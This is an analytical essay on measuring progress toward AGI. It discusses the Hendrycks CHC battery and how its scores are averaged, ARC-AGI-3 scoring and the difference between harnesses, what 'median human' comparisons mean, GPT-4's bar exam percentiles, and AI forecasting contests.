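No model released in 2026 seems to have a published score. In August, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still used the 2025 scores.

The clearest improvement since then is in adaptation, the sorting-rule task in the table, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this task to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of its levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, although it did so with OpenAI's own harness. Adaptation is worth only one point, so if Astra passed the sorting-rule task and otherwise matched GPT-5, its total would be 58%.

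Vision has very likely improved too, since Astra can operate ordinary software from screenshots, but it is hard to say how many points that adds. Full marks for visual reasoning alone require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills from mental rotation to reading a clock.

The progress that attracted the most attention in 2026 would not raise the total score. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics, so a model that proved the Navier–Stokes result would get the same mark. This ceiling is reasonable for a test of whether a system has the abilities of an educated person, but it means the total can stay the same while models improve enormously.

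In October 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers reposted Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja added that newer models had made the forecast look more likely. A model can't reach 95% without at least half marks for storing memories. Khoja and Hiscott think this will take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and that ordinary research and engineering should close the other gaps.

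### Combining ten scores into one

Suppose a model scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 900 ÷ 10 = 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. The better summary depends on how far strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both as cases of one formula, the power mean:

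M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

- s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains.
- p sets how much compensation the formula allows. Lower values allow less.

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and tends to the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1.

| Rule | Assumption about compensation | GPT-5 | Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% |
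|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else | 57% | 90% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Low scores count even more heavily | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | Only the weakest domain matters | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average (p from −1 to 1) | A mixture of the first three | 24% | About 36% |

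Fourati reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, using an earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%. The argument for a stricter rule is that human abilities depend on one another. For example, learning needs durable memory, and reasoning needs working memory. A system that entirely lacks one of these abilities therefore shouldn't count as nearly general. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and they warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores with the total.

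Fourati's 24% average is very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If GPT-5 had passed just one of the 1-point memory tests, such as recalling a story, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 0% to 49% and Fourati's average would have roughly doubled, to about 48%. Passing one such test seems unlikely to bring a system that much closer to general intelligence.

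Fourati gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16%, because the calculation replaces zeros with one millionth so that the formula still works. With one billionth instead, the figure would be about 8%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because one could just as easily choose benchmarks on which GPT-5 scored near 57%.

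The right averaging rule depends on the work. If each assignment in an office needed only one of the ten abilities, and all ten came up equally often, the model with nine perfect scores would complete 90% of the assignments, which equals its arithmetic mean. If every assignment needed all ten, it would complete none. Most jobs are presumably somewhere in between, and no averaging rule can show where a particular job falls without information about its tasks.

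The choice of formula doesn't affect whether a system qualifies as AGI under the original definition, because these formulas all give 100% only when all ten domains are at 100%. It does affect statements like "GPT-5 is roughly halfway to AGI". A different and equally defensible formula could change "halfway" to "a quarter of the way" or "nowhere".

Google DeepMind avoids the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* by not combining the scores. It proposes ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and would place a system within the range of human scores on each. It says that a system above the human median on all ten matches at least half of the people in the sample. But different people score above the median on different faculties. If the ten scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 is above the median on all of them. A system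 could therefore match or beat the median on every faculty while most people in the sample each outperform it on at least one.

### Equal weights and the educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI. Reasoning tests predict people's scores on other mental tests well, but they may not do so for models. The researchers accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice makes little difference for GPT-5, since doubling the weight of any one domain would leave its total between 52% and 61%.

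The weights inside the domains are harder to defend. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points and having a natural-sounding voice is worth 2, twice as much as planning or adaptation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues more generally that CHC theory has an independent scientific basis but the choice of weights, the adaptation of the tests and the final certification do not, so whoever makes these choices should disclose them.

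That paper also praises the "well-educated adult" as a precise standard, but it is unclear which people the phrase covers, and the tests are often much harder than it suggests. A top grade on an Advanced Placement exam puts a student at roughly the 80th percentile or above among those who take it, and full marks for induction require the 90th percentile. Full marks for mathematics include multivariable calculus. One memory test requires recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words two days later, which few people could manage, and a test of visual generation asks for a short realistic video. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the abilities tested.

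They published no total score for any group of people, so Google DeepMind's complaint that earlier efforts lack robust human comparisons seems fair. If typical college graduates scored 75%, for example, GPT-5 would trail them by 18 points, rather than the 43 points its score of 57% suggests. Google DeepMind proposes giving a large sample of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI.

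### Leaving out the body

CHC theory covers more than the ten domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities from a standard 2009 account, including smell, touch, awareness of bodily movement and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues drop these because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also draws on CHC theory, makes sensory and motor abilities one of its five domains, and Google DeepMind includes control of a body or robot under the faculty of generating outputs.

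Leaving out movement makes sense for a definition of general intelligence, as Stephen Hawking's case suggests. But the same reasoning applies to sight and hearing, which the battery includes. Someone blind from birth would lose the 10 points for visual processing and the 4 for visual working memory, and could score at most 86%. That person would probably score zero under the geometric mean. Neither score would be a good measure of the person's intelligence. The tests of sight and hearing are easier to justify as a measure of what a system could do in an office, but then it is odd to exclude handling objects, since many other jobs require it.

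### Whether notes count as memory

The zero for memory storage has the largest effect on any strict total, and it depends partly on what the grader counts as memory. One 1-point test is whether a model still follows a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, a week later. ChatGPT could already save preferences between conversations when GPT-5 came out. Hendrycks and colleagues must have left this feature out or judged it inadequate, and they don't say which.

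They regard such aids as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model with a large context window can reread a whole project each time instead of remembering it. They object that this takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. They see a similar drawback in searching a database, which retrieves facts without giving the model an integrated memory of its own experience. They suggest that real long-term storage might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

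Google DeepMind, by contrast, would judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools. This is partly because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Google DeepMind admits that this approach makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It also admits that some tools would spoil some tests, as web search would spoil a test of memory for historical events.

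The objection about long projects has weakened since 2025, because Astra can now work for several days and keep notes. It hardly matters to an employer whether a client's address is stored in the model or in a file, as long as the system looks it up when needed. People use address books too, so a fair comparison would let both people and the AI consult written records.

Notes are a poorer substitute for learning through practice. A new bookkeeper gets faster and learns to spot invoices that look wrong, often without being able to write down how. Most of the battery's storage tests instead measure recall of names, stories, lists and exact wording, which a good filing system could store more reliably than any person. Only 1 of the 10 points is for learning a procedure and carrying it out later, and even its examples are explicit steps that would fit in a note. If graders counted notes, a system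 could therefore get most of the marks for memory storage without getting any better at its job from one month to the next.

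## Learning an unfamiliar task as efficiently as people do

Hendrycks and colleagues' battery mostly measures abilities that a system already has. A new employee also has to pick up tasks that nobody has fully explained. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and has been building tests of that efficiency since 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, now runs them. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, is the benchmark of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

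### From puzzles to games

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing answers to old puzzles doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

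Language models were very bad at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Three months later, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles of the same kind that take people about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By March 2026, The Decoder described both tests as effectively saturated, meaning the best systems scored too close to the top for the tests to be of much further use.

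Some of that improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, few puzzles on the real test would be unfamiliar. The report cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The model's prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors, but in its reasoning it matched the numbers to the colors that ARC puzzles use. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

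ARC-AGI-3, released in late March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out both and then plan a way to reach the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't matter.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as keys or green for "go", to test learning rather than knowledge. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, to make sure that players could almost never pass the later levels by luck.

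ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practicing on the public games helps less.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many levels a player finishes and how many actions the player takes. An action is anything that affects the game, such as a key press or a click. Thinking is free. For each level that the player finishes:

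level score = (baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

The baseline is the number of actions a human reference player needed. If the baseline is 50 and the player being scored takes 72 actions, the score is (50 ÷ 72)² = 0.48, or 48%. Without the squaring, it would be 69%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize players who get through by trying everything.

A level that the player doesn't finish scores zero. The score for the whole game is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A player who matches the baseline on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, which is also 48%. So a score of 48% could come from someone who finished the whole game a little slowly or from someone who never finished it.

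At launch, the baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%. Soon afterward, in April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap on a single level to 115%, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. One reason was that in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put the best possible result out of reach however well the player did afterward. The other was that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still have scored below 100% overall. A whole game still can't score more than 100%, and the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

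The "median player" is the median only among people who finished the level. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if four people finish a level, the baseline is the third-fastest of those four, however many others gave up. On one of the public games, only 2 of 12 players finished the last level. The baseline there is the slower of those two, even though that person ranks near the top of all 12 players.

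### How people can score both 100% and 48%

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. These figures are compatible because the first is the share of games that people can solve and the second is the average tester's score.

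ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. It paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and gave them one attempt at each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people solved it, and otherwise dropped or revised it. The 100% is therefore a result of how ARC Prize chose the games, and it doesn't show that any single person could solve them all.

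The share of games that a group solves between them can be much higher than the share its average member solves. Suppose ten people try the same ten games, each person solves four, and each game is solved by four people. The group has then solved 100% of the games, but the average person has solved 40%.

The real figures are close to this. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished every level in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, while only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. A player must finish the last level to score 100% on a game, so at most 42% of these attempts could have scored 100%. The average can still be 48% because people who got stuck earned credit for the levels they had finished, while people who finished slowly lost some credit.

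The same thing happened with an earlier ARC test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study of 1,729 online workers who averaged 64% on one set of puzzles. The study assigned ten workers to each puzzle, and all ten failed only 1% of the puzzles.

ARC Prize's contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI compares what a group of people can solve between them with what one system solves alone. Comparing a model with the average tester is fairer, and the models of March 2026 were still far behind by that measure, at under 1% against 48%. The forum writer momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That is too harsh, since ARC Prize published its formula and most of what readers need to criticize it.

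The 48% could be too low or too high as an estimate of the average person's score. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although the testers didn't ask anyone to stop until 20 minutes had passed. Many people seem to have given up, which was sensible because a solved game paid $5 and there were easier ones to try. With more at stake, they would probably have scored higher. On the other hand, the logs that ARC Prize released cover the public games, which are easier than the private ones used to test models, so the average person might score below 48% on the private ones.

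### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

When the benchmark launched, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. A system would get about the same score by finishing only the tutorial level, at the baseline pace, in 1 game out of 13. ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by the next generation of models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

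Scores then rose very quickly. The results below are all for games that ARC Prize keeps private. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports the results ARC Prize announced on December 4.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Not reported |
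| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels, and that median counts only people who completed the level. Astra was therefore faster than the typical successful player on those levels, which is a higher standard than "the median tested human" suggests. The score can't show how much better than people Astra is, because a system that needed half as many actions as the baseline on every level would still score 100%.

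The score also measures efficiency only by the number of actions, not by money spent. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $17 per game, including session fees and bonuses. So Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did, but at about 20 times the price. The score also ignores what a model learned before the game began, although Chollet's own definition of intelligence gives a system less credit for the same skill if it started with more knowledge. ARC Prize instead tries to design games in which such knowledge is of little use.

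### What the two harnesses preserve

The two harnesses differ in what they send the model, before each move, about the game so far.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes it as carrying forward the notes the model chooses to keep. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

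The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own system for managing long conversations. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, it summarizes the older material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls "compaction". With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison probably favors OpenAI, because Sol's score is for the public games. ARC Prize never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard, so the Opus score is presumably for the harder private games. If Sol had improved by the same proportion on the private games, it would have scored about 22%.

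Many reports in September made a similar mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9%, which came from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that The Next Web's own coverage had done the same. With the standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for models released so close together.

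### Which score belongs to the model

ARC Prize argued in its technical report that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with a new task, just as the human testers got no briefing. It also had evidence that such help can be misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game they had not seen, but on another game the score stayed at 0%. Such a harness contains some of its designers' ideas about how to play, which suit some games and not others.

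The Next Web makes a different argument for the standard score. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum reasoning. If the software around a model matters more than how much the model reasons, it seems odd to attribute the result to the model.

The case for the adapter is that it contains no advice about the games. It preserves only what happened in the game and what the model produced. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work this way and that ChatGPT and Codex use the same features. Chollet accepted in July that general settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to all users, though he thought comparing companies that use different settings might be a problem.

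People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A person playing under the standard harness's conditions would be a little like Henry Molaison, the patient who could no longer form lasting memories, playing with a notebook. They would probably do badly at these games, but we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at reasoning about the games.

If the adapter alone explained The Next Web's figure, it should have worked as well for Sol, but the same two features brought Sol only to 38.3%, and on easier games. Most of the difference between that and 99.9% must come from Astra. The figure does suggest that keeping a usable record of the game may matter more than keeping the private reasoning, since there should have been little reasoning to keep with reasoning switched off.

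Besides, techniques that start in the harness can later become part of the model. The technical report gives the example of asking a model to reason step by step, which began as an outside technique and was later built into OpenAI's o1. ARC Prize predicted in March that the best harness ideas would also be built into models.

On balance, the adapter score is better for comparing a model with people, and the standard score is better for comparing models with each other. The standard score also measures how well a model decides what to write down, which is useful in itself. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be better at that than GPT-6.2 Astra.

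The choice matters less for the comparison with an ordinary person. Even with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, and Astra was playing the harder games. Among the December models in the table, only Gemini 4 Argon, at 49.8%, is close enough to 48% for the harness to decide the matter. (OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but ARC Prize's own count of solved games makes 48% believable.)

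### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it published its human data in April, it said that AGI did not yet exist. In a statement that OpenAI published at the launch, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described Astra's September result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His statement covered only the benchmark, and ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. One hundred and thirty-five games can't represent every skill, and these games are unusually tidy. Nothing changes until the player acts, every level has a definite way to win, and most people who succeed do so in about eight minutes.

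Still, the result went beyond what ARC Prize had thought models could do. In its March technical report, ARC Prize said that AI reasoning was tied to what a model already knew, and that even the latest models had only a limited ability to handle new domains. Astra adapted efficiently to private games that were designed to make prior knowledge useless. The March view could still be right if OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games. Outsiders can't rule that out, and ARC Prize thinks something like it happened with the two earlier tests. But the private games were deliberately made different from the public ones, so this explanation is less plausible for the games than it was for the puzzles in the earlier tests.

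ARC Prize's 2026 competition shows why a system's preparation matters. Entrants build programs specifically for these tests and run them without an internet connection. The winner on ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, although on a different set of private games. The runner-up finished 1.4 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Nobody would call these programs general intelligence, because they may be unable to do anything else. A high score is therefore evidence of generality only if the system was not built for the games.

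Researchers also disagree about whether counting actions measures reasoning. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that the count reveals differences that a pass-or-fail result would hide, but argues that two players can be equally efficient without having formed the same ideas about the game. It suggests that a better test of reasoning would change a relevant feature of the task and check whether the player's reasoning changes to match. This objection is more serious for claims about how models think than for claims about what they can do, because an employer who wants someone to learn new software quickly can be satisfied with efficiency alone.

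Each ARC test has lasted less time than the one before: five years for ARC-AGI-1, about one year for ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize expected to keep replacing them, because it sees its job as measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. The first three tests used tasks that ordinary people could do in minutes. If the fourth requires a kind of invention that most people rarely manage, failing it won't show that a model falls short of the median human.

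## Who the median human is

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made "median human" a stock phrase in the AGI debate. Many people first read it in New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), which quotes him calling AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The remark was already a year old and seems to come from an August 2022 summit interview with Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board. Hoffman's investment firm, Greylock, later re-broadcast the interview in *AI for the Next Era*. Video Highlight's summary of the recording, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, places the definition about 27 minutes in, in a chapter called "Define AGI".

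IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* quotes a longer version of the remark, in which Altman says AGI could do "anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing", including learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder. IBTimes UK, following Business Insider, credits the remark to a 2022 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast. This is probably a mistake, because the words closely match the summary of the Hoffman interview, and New York Magazine dates an appearance by Altman on Fridman's podcast to March 2023.

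So Altman had in mind somebody who works at a computer, whom an employer would be happy to hire, and who can learn a new profession. The median adult doesn't fit that description very well. Most adults would probably never qualify as doctors, and employers don't hire programmers at random from the population. The technology writer Daniel Miessler noticed this problem early. In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, he points out that the median IQ is 100 and guesses that a competent co-worker in demanding office work needs closer to 120, which is the 91st percentile on the usual scale. If that guess is roughly right, the "median human" is very different from the person "that you could hire."

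Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute also objected that comparing AI to median or average humans is "a bit offensive". The comparison is hard to test until someone specifies which people it covers.

### Adults, workers and applicants

Take a claim that a model matches the median human at bookkeeping. At least five groups could supply the median:

| Comparator population | The person in the middle | What a match would establish |
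|---|---|---|
| All adults | Has never kept accounts | Very little about bookkeeping |
| All workers | Has a job, but a different one | Not much more |
| Working bookkeepers | Has done the job for years | The model does the work about as well as people do it now |
| Applicants for a bookkeeping job | Depends on the pay and on who is looking | The model is as good as a typical candidate |
| Adults after a month's training | A beginner | The model can do what an ordinary person could soon learn |

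*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls the whole world population the ideal reference, though it concedes that large countries such as India and China can dominate it. It also says the choice of reference isn't very important, just as it isn't for units like the meter or the Celsius degree. A fixed scale can be used to compare AI systems and different groups of people. For instance, educated students who take PISA, an international school test, might be above the world average at monitoring their own thinking and below it in everyday customary knowledge.

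That is right about scales, but whether a model is above the median still depends on the reference group, even though its position relative to another model does not. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit can change whether a room is "above zero" but not which of two rooms is warmer. Majumdar calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" and considers it useless for a theoretical definition of AGI, but a claim about workers calls for that kind of comparison. Median household income is also a sociological figure, and its meaning is clear because statisticians say which households they mean.

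Of the five groups, applicants are the hardest to define. Good candidates find jobs quickly and stop applying, while weak ones keep applying. Suppose 50 good bookkeepers and 50 weak ones look for work, and the good ones need 2 applications each to get a job while the weak ones need 10. Employers then receive 100 applications from good bookkeepers and 500 from weak ones, so the median application comes from a weak bookkeeper even though half the people are good. A model that beat the median application might still be worse than anyone the firm would have hired. Higher pay would also attract better applicants and raise the median, without any change in the model.

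Working bookkeepers are a more stable group, but they are also a selected one, because some of the worst have left or lost their jobs and some of the best have been promoted to other work.

Whichever group one chooses, the conditions matter as much:

- **Training.** If most members of a group have never learned chess, a program that merely makes legal moves plays better than the group's median member. After a month of lessons for everybody, it wouldn't.
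- **Tools.** A bookkeeper without accounting software is doing a different job.
- **Time.** A tester who allows an hour for a task that normally takes a day is partly measuring speed.
- **Pay.** People who earn nothing extra for careful work may not do careful work. Many of the people who tried the ARC-AGI-3 games gave up within minutes, when a solved game was worth $5.

Altman's wording fits an occupation better than it fits humanity as a whole. The median person working in the occupation, with the normal tools and pay, is the closest match to the co-worker an employer already has. The promise that AGI could *learn* to be a doctor is a separate claim, and testing it would require the beginners in the last row of the table.

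### One bar exam score, four percentiles

The best-known example of a percentile that depended on the comparison group is GPT-4's bar exam result. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and put that score at about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez examined this percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) and found that it seemed to be based on people who had taken the exam in February. February candidates score much lower than July candidates, and many of them are retaking the exam after failing in July.

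Martínez left the score alone and changed the comparison:

| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | Not estimated |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Only the people in the last row can become lawyers, and GPT-4 scored slightly below their median. On the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions are, it scored far below that median. Some of these percentiles are estimates that rest on assumptions about how scores are distributed, so the difference between the 48th and 50th percentiles isn't meaningful. Errors in those assumptions could not explain the much larger fall from the 90th percentile to the 48th.

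We can infer little from this about the models of December 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-4. But even for a stronger model, the result depends on which group we take the median from, unless the model beats nearly everyone in every group. And the median score among people who passed only shows how newly qualified lawyers do on an exam, which is different from how well the median practicing lawyer serves a client.

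### Forecasters

More recent data comes from predicting world events, where people and AI systems can answer the same questions at the same time and nobody can look up the answers. Forecasting also has no natural pass mark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A forecaster's score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of people whose ability we already understand.

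The forecasting website Metaculus runs an open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, several times a year. In the spring 2026 edition, a bot running a Claude 4.5 model placed 33rd out of 1,130 people, in the top 3%, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also placed 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the median, so everyone ahead of it was in that group. Entrants collect points as they go, so many of the other 1,076 probably finished low just because they had answered fewer questions. The bot's place in the top 3% therefore partly reflects how many questions it answered. In the two previous tournaments, a bot placed 37th of 551 people and then 23rd of 539, and was below the median of the active forecasters both times.

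Neither group is the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with both the public and superforecasters. In October 2025, the median member of the public ranked 22nd on its leaderboard, behind several language models, while the best superforecaster score was still ahead of the models. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. So AI already forecast better than the median member of the public, but not better than superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the same institute, reports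 that the gap to superforecasters more or less closed in July 2026.

AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. While the tournament was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* warned that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests, even though its author works with one of the AI forecasting companies and had an incentive to say the opposite.

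Metaculus also runs a stricter contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters faces a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
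| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap, 0.26 points before rounding, has a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were really equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But a high p-value doesn't show that the teams are equal. If this one came from an ordinary t-test, it implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so the professionals could be ahead or behind by that much. That rules out a gap like the 20 points of 2025, which is real progress, but the true gap could still be not much smaller than the 8.9 points of late 2024.

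The individual rankings are closer to the question about a median worker. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best bot outranked the other six and, on this count, beat the median professional. But that bot was singled out because of its results, whereas an employer would have to choose a bot before the season. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A claim that AI matches the median human should therefore specify which AIs it covers, as well as which humans.

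Telling the Future says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the professionals in a contest do so, a tie is between AI alone and people using AI. This suggests that the people added nothing to what the AI could do alone, which is arguably a stronger result for AI than a tie with unaided people. But using AI also makes the seasons hard to compare, because the human team improves whenever the models do.

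### Beating every median without being the median person

All of these comparisons involve a single task. Jobs have many, and then "the median human" can mean the median score on each task or the person in the middle overall. Suppose three workers in an office do three tasks, and each worker is excellent at one of them, ordinary at another and terrible at the third:

| | Invoices | Payroll | Customer calls | Total |
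|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Worker B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Worker C | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The model beats the median on every task, while each worker only matches the median on one task and falls far below it on another. The model also has the highest total score, so it looks better than anyone in the office.

Whether the model is actually better depends on how the office divides the work. If A does all the invoices, B the payroll and C the calls, every task is done at a 9, and replacing them with copies of the model would lower every task to a 6. If instead each worker has to handle a whole client alone, and one botched task loses the client, each worker's overall performance is limited by their weakest task, which is a 1. Even a model that scored 4 on everything would then be an improvement, despite being below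 the median on every task.

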